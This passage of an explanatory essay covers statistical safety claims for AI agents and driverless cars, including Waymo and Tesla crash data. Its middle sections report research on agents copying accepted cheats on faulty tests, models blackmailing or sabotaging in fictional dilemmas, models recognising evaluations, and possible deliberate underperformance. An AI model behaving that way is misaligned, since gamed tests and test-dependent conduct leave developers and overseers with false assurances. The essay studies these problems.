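Here one request in *n* has an elicitation probability above Q(n), and *C* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend the curve. In the following invented example, the logarithm shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

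| Requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who saw only 1,000 refusals would have no warning of this. The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment, which may be high even if no single request is very risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

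Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ten, was off by a factor of about 250. A developer who relied on the new method would still underestimate the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

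They also tried the method on behaviour closer to an agent's. They gave a model thousands of job descriptions and multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does with tools and a long task.

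The method assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt after each refusal or customers who find new uses for the agent. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the curve to extend further, but a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion spans six orders of magnitude. The refund agent's developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide which requests to investigate, but a forecast that is often wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for claiming that the agent is just within a limit.

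### When agents copy one another

The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, and trials may not be independent when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

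When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

As a rough calculation, suppose 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating first. If they worked separately, about one would cheat on average. If they share a record, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats. If the check accepts that cheat and 94% of the team then follow, the average share of cheats in the next round is about 66%. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of nine.

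Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system had accepted anything. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Of 68 agents that worked alone and had seen no one else's work, 30 cheated after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A description of an agent's operating domain should therefore include its tools and permissions, whose work it can see, and what it reads about how the system judges its work.

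Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the spread depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated. Statistically, a network of 256 agents in which nobody cheats may be closer to one successful trial than to 256. To support a claim that cheating breaks out in fewer than 1% of networks, a developer would need about 300 separate networks without an outbreak.

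Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, which would support a cheating rate below about 3.5% if the trials were independent. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats less may depend on the setting.

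Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, false proofs spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted result, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. It is harder to tell how much copying contributes in such cases. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that in one incident, the agents that found the others' messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw the cheat.

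### Training to the test

A developer who finds a failure will naturally train the model not to repeat it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how this training can make the test unreliable. The test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of cases.

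They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

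In another set of training examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on these examples improved the test result by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in an audit. This is stronger evidence of a general improvement because the training examples differed so much from the test.

The same score can therefore support a strong claim or a weak one, depending on what the developer trained on. The same doubt arises if engineers tune a car on the cut-ins used to test it. A developer can guard against this by keeping some kinds of test out of training and reporting those results separately. OpenAI did this for one set of attacks on Astra, in which half the attacks came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data. Anthropic's audits are also limited, because they cover a finite set of failures and the company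 designed the audits itself. Kutasov and colleagues accept that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that the developer has kept out of training can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, the result can overstate or understate how safe the model is. The model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A model might also undermine an inability claim by deliberately doing worse on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of this.

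Models recognise tests often enough to matter. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that showed signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the suspicions a model states in writing as only a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

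The bias from a model recognising tests depends on how often it recognises them and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves in 1% of all other cases. If it recognises 43% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.57%, a modest error compared with others in a safety claim. If it recognises 99% of them, the measured rate is 0.01%, a hundred times too low.

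In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's analysis linked internal signs that the model recognised a test to a choice it made. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, since without that estimate a reader can't correct the audit results for test recognition.

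Other evidence on the effect is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which stated recognition of a test had little effect on behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

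*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that testers check for test recognition and then narrow the claim to what the results support. For the refund agent, the developer might claim that this version, working alone, handled 3,000 cases acceptably and showed signs of recognising 5% of them as tests. The developer could also make the tests look more like ordinary work by replaying recorded customer cases on a copy of the shop's software. OpenAI ran a similar simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Replayed cases also have a realistic mix of easy and hard work, at least for the period when the shop recorded them.

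## Checking the claim against experience in service

A claimed failure rate is also a forecast. If a car crashes in at most one cut-in in 100,000, it should crash at most about twice in the next 200,000 cut-ins. The twenty-car fleet described earlier would take about seven months to meet that many, and a thousand cars would take under five days.

To check the forecast, the company has to record:

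- how often each scenario occurs, by road, weather, time of day and software version
- failures in each band of difficulty, next to the number forecast for that band
- situations that match no listed scenario, and their share of all encounters
- near misses, such as late braking that did not end in a collision

Near misses give the earliest warning because they are more common than crashes. Suppose one late braking in 50 leads to a collision. Then a forecast of two crashes implies 100 late brakings. If the car gets worse by half, it will have about three crashes, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. But it will also brake late about 150 times, which is five standard errors above the forecast. The record will omit some near misses, however, because a car that never detects a cyclist doesn't register how close it came.

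### Seven crashes where the claim predicted two

Suppose the fleet has seven crashes in those 200,000 cut-ins. If crashes occur independently and the forecast of two is right, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

e^(−2) × 2^k / k!

The probabilities for zero to six crashes add up to 99.5%, so the chance of seven or more is about 0.5%. Either something very unlikely has happened or the claim is wrong. If the claim is wrong, the developer can find out which part by comparing the bands. These figures are invented.

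| Cut-ins | Encounters forecast | Crashes forecast | Encounters recorded | Crashes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, of known kinds | 200 | 1.0 | 600 | 3 |
| Ordinary, of known kinds | 199,000 | 0.6 | 198,500 | 0 |
| Of unseen kinds | 800 | 0.4 | 900 | 4 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2.0 | 200,000 | 7 |

The developer should revise the exposure figures first, because the fleet measures exposure directly and records far more exposure events than crashes. Severe cut-ins were three times as common as forecast, perhaps because other drivers have learned that the car gives way. Using the recorded exposures raises the forecast to about four crashes and the chance of seven or more to about 12%.

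The developer checks the failure rates next. The old rate for severe cut-ins predicts three crashes in 600 encounters, which matches the record, so the developer can keep that rate. Unseen kinds of cut-in led to four crashes, but the old rate predicts 0.45, and the chance of four or more at that rate is about 0.1%. The developer had assumed one failure in every 2,000 such cut-ins, and the record suggests about one in 225. The developer recalculates the test weights last because they depend on both exposure and failure rates.

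The 0.5% is not the probability that the claim is true, and it holds only if crashes are independent. For example, when seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May 2026, the evidence was closer to one failure than to seven. Passing the check is also weak evidence for the claim, because a fleet with double the claimed crash rate would still have fewer than seven crashes 89% of the time.

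### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Waymo has published the largest comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is 0.67 such crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or 841 fewer in total.

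The human figure comes from police records and official estimates of miles driven. For this figure, Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would lower the calculated reduction from 90% to 66%.

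Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It includes every crash in which someone was hurt and there was contact with the Waymo car, regardless of fault. If a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two other cars swerve into each other, Waymo does not count that crash. Police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so the comparison is fair, but it misses some of the harm a driverless car could cause.

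Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by treating crashes as independent events. The published rates imply about 183 injury crashes, which gives a range of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction. This range doesn't include uncertainty about unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police receive no report of 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo makes no correction and still finds a reduction of 82%.

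The comparison is with all drivers, a lower standard than the attentive NIEON model that Waymo uses in simulation. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data don't include it.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers would have about three deaths over this distance. A fleet half as deadly would have one or two, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. This makes a lower death rate likely, but an automated system could fail differently from people, with fewer crashes overall and a larger share of them fatal.

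The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. There were no deaths, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance.

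Their study depends on subjective judgments and on Waymo's own mileage figures. The results also varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. In almost half of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries, which seems a good answer. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, and more data from the same places won't remove that limit.

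### A good average with a repeated failure inside it

Waymo's average combines very different results for different kinds of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead, and that other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often than they rear-ended cars with human drivers, though this difference could be due to chance.

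A rare scenario can have little or no effect on the average. If Waymo's cars had injured people in another 20 crashes at school buses, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 80%. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues that people should judge the technology by data collected over millions of miles rather than by a viral video or an isolated incident, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is right for a claim about the average, but a single incident can be strong evidence against a claim about one scenario. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass at most one stopped school bus in a million, and they have met 10,000. If the claim is true, the chance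 of even one violation is at most about 1%, so a single video of a violation is strong evidence against it. A company should therefore make a separate forecast for any scenario in which a failure could kill someone, even if the scenario barely affects the average.

### When the software and the roads change

In December 2025, Koopman listed several threats to conclusions drawn from mileage, in the mailing-list discussion that Strigini joined. Any software update or change in the conditions where the cars drive may invalidate earlier experience. The human baseline is hard to establish, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one, for example by counting only paid insurance claims or crashes that were mostly their car's fault. Koopman also argues that net failure rates leave out "risk hot-spots", such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

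The threat from updates is serious because injury crashes are too rare to be a useful test of each version. At Waymo's average rate, 4 million miles a week, a pace it has already exceeded, would produce 2.7 injury crashes. Suppose the company investigates any week with seven or more, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the crash rate hadn't changed. If an update doubled the rate, there would still be a 70% chance that a given week wouldn't trigger an investigation.

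Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It argues that separating them by version would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' systems when studying features such as automatic braking. Waymo relies on its release process to show that a new version is safe, and uses the fleet's record to check that process. If many versions released in the same way have all been safe, the next one probably will be too.

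Some evidence supports this. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at about 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. Teoh and colleagues' result is close to those of earlier studies, including one from when Google ran the project. They take this as a sign that the company has maintained its level of safety while the technology and its operational design domain changed.

But a cumulative figure changes slowly. If the crash rate had doubled over the last 51 million miles, the total reduction would have dropped only from 82% to about 79%. If it had doubled over the last 17 million miles, the total reduction would have dropped by about one percentage point. The release process also let through the school-bus fault in August 2025.

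A company can make a stronger case for applying evidence from the old version to the new one by running both at the same time. It can install the update on a tenth of the fleet and compare near misses in the same cities during the same weeks, which removes differences in traffic and weather. It should also rerun the scenario tests and count old miles in full only for scenarios where the car behaves the same after the update.

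Side-by-side comparison doesn't help in a new city because there is no old version to compare against. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places Waymo hasn't entered yet. None of the cities in Waymo's analysis gets much snow, for example, so 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

### The dispute over Tesla's figures in Europe

Koopman's warning about flattering baselines applies to a dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road at all times. Tesla and its executives have claimed that it is up to ten times safer than a human driver. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of material Tesla sent to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands. One slide included the claim that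 cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Independent researchers called the comparisons invalid and said the slide's comparison depended on the unrealistic assumption that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle on American roads and each be at least seven times safer than the one it replaced.

An ordinary system can easily appear to perform this well. Suppose, for example, that drivers crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles in cities, and that a system crashes at the same rates.

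| | System | Average driver |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on motorways | 80% | 30% |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| Crashes counted | Airbag deployments only, 40% of all crashes | All |
| Published rate per million miles | 0.32 | 1.55 |

The system appears to travel almost five times farther between crashes, although it is no safer on any road. Comparing new cars with a national fleet that includes old ones would widen the gap. With a driver-assistance system, drivers also prevent crashes by taking over, so the figure can't show how safe the system would be alone.

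Using inconsistent definitions of a crash can also make driverless cars look more dangerous than human drivers when they are safer. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any severity, or about 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these rates would make Waymo's crash rate look 83% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

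Tesla says that FSD is much safer than human driving and that the documents from the Dutch safety review are confidential. The Dutch regulator, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. It told Reuters that it had not relied on Tesla's statistics and had done its own extensive testing on tracks and public roads. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW won't say how it measured safety because it considers the details Tesla's commercial secrets, and that Tesla had pressed for this secrecy since late 2024. If RDW's tests were sound, the misleading slides may have had no effect on the approval. Outsiders can't check whether they were sound, and they don't know what failure rate the approval implies, so they have no forecast to compare with crashes in service.

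### What manufacturers will have to report

UN Regulation No. 185 will require manufacturers to monitor their cars after approval and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes these requirements for the parallel global rules. The draft guidance contains reporting templates and defines thresholds for critical occurrences (GlobalAutoRegs). In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs).

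The usefulness of such reports depends heavily on their details, as American experience shows. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records in NHTSA's database described only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and duplicates. Companies had also blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. The United States has no national requirement to report mileage, so the study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and mode of operation.

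A list of occurrences without mileage can reveal a fault but can't test a forecast. An authority that wants to repeat the seven-crash check also needs the number of encounters in each scenario and the manufacturer's forecast from before the release. Driver-assistance systems present a similar problem. Antonio Avenoso, head of the European Transport Safety Council, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026) that Europe's safety monitoring has not kept up with cars that can steer, brake and overtake by themselves.

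### Whether the public has become part of the test

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) considers this reliance on monitoring a problem in itself. He studied the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving, which limits cars to an operational design domain, judges them by their overall behaviour in scenarios, and shifts much of the checking to public roads and to the period after sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how the cars will behave, and the public become subjects in an ever-expanding experiment.

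This is hard to dispute as a description. The regulation's preamble calls for documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime (EUR-Lex), but no test before release can establish that, because both the software and the traffic will change. The objection is strongest for pedestrians and other drivers, who bear some of the risk but did not choose to ride in the car.

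The main reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled releasing cars only slightly safer than people and compared it with waiting years for much safer ones. Releasing the slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm. But this assumes that the early cars are already safer than people, and nobody can be sure of that when they are released.

Staged release tests a safety claim while exposing fewer people to harm if the claim is wrong. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. The rate for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo's cars had crashed at ten times that rate, they would have had one or two injury crashes in 2020, but about 400 if the company had started at the 2024 scale.

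A clean first stage provides only limited support for the next one. By the 3/n rule, if the first stage covers *n* miles without a certain kind of failure and the next covers *m* miles, the expected number of such failures in the next stage could be as high as

3 × m / n

Waymo's mileage in Phoenix grew about fourfold a year on average, which could bring up to 12 failures of a kind not seen before. In San Francisco it grew about fourteenfold a year between 2022 and 2024, which could bring up to 42. A company that notices the first few and stops will have far fewer, so fast reporting protects people as much as expanding in small steps does. Before each stage, the company should write down how many failures, and of what kind, will make it pause or withdraw cars.

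Some failures appear only in large fleets, such as hundreds of cars calling for remote help during a power cut. A company can't discover these failures by watching twenty cars, so it has to simulate them and have a plan for getting the whole fleet safely off the road.
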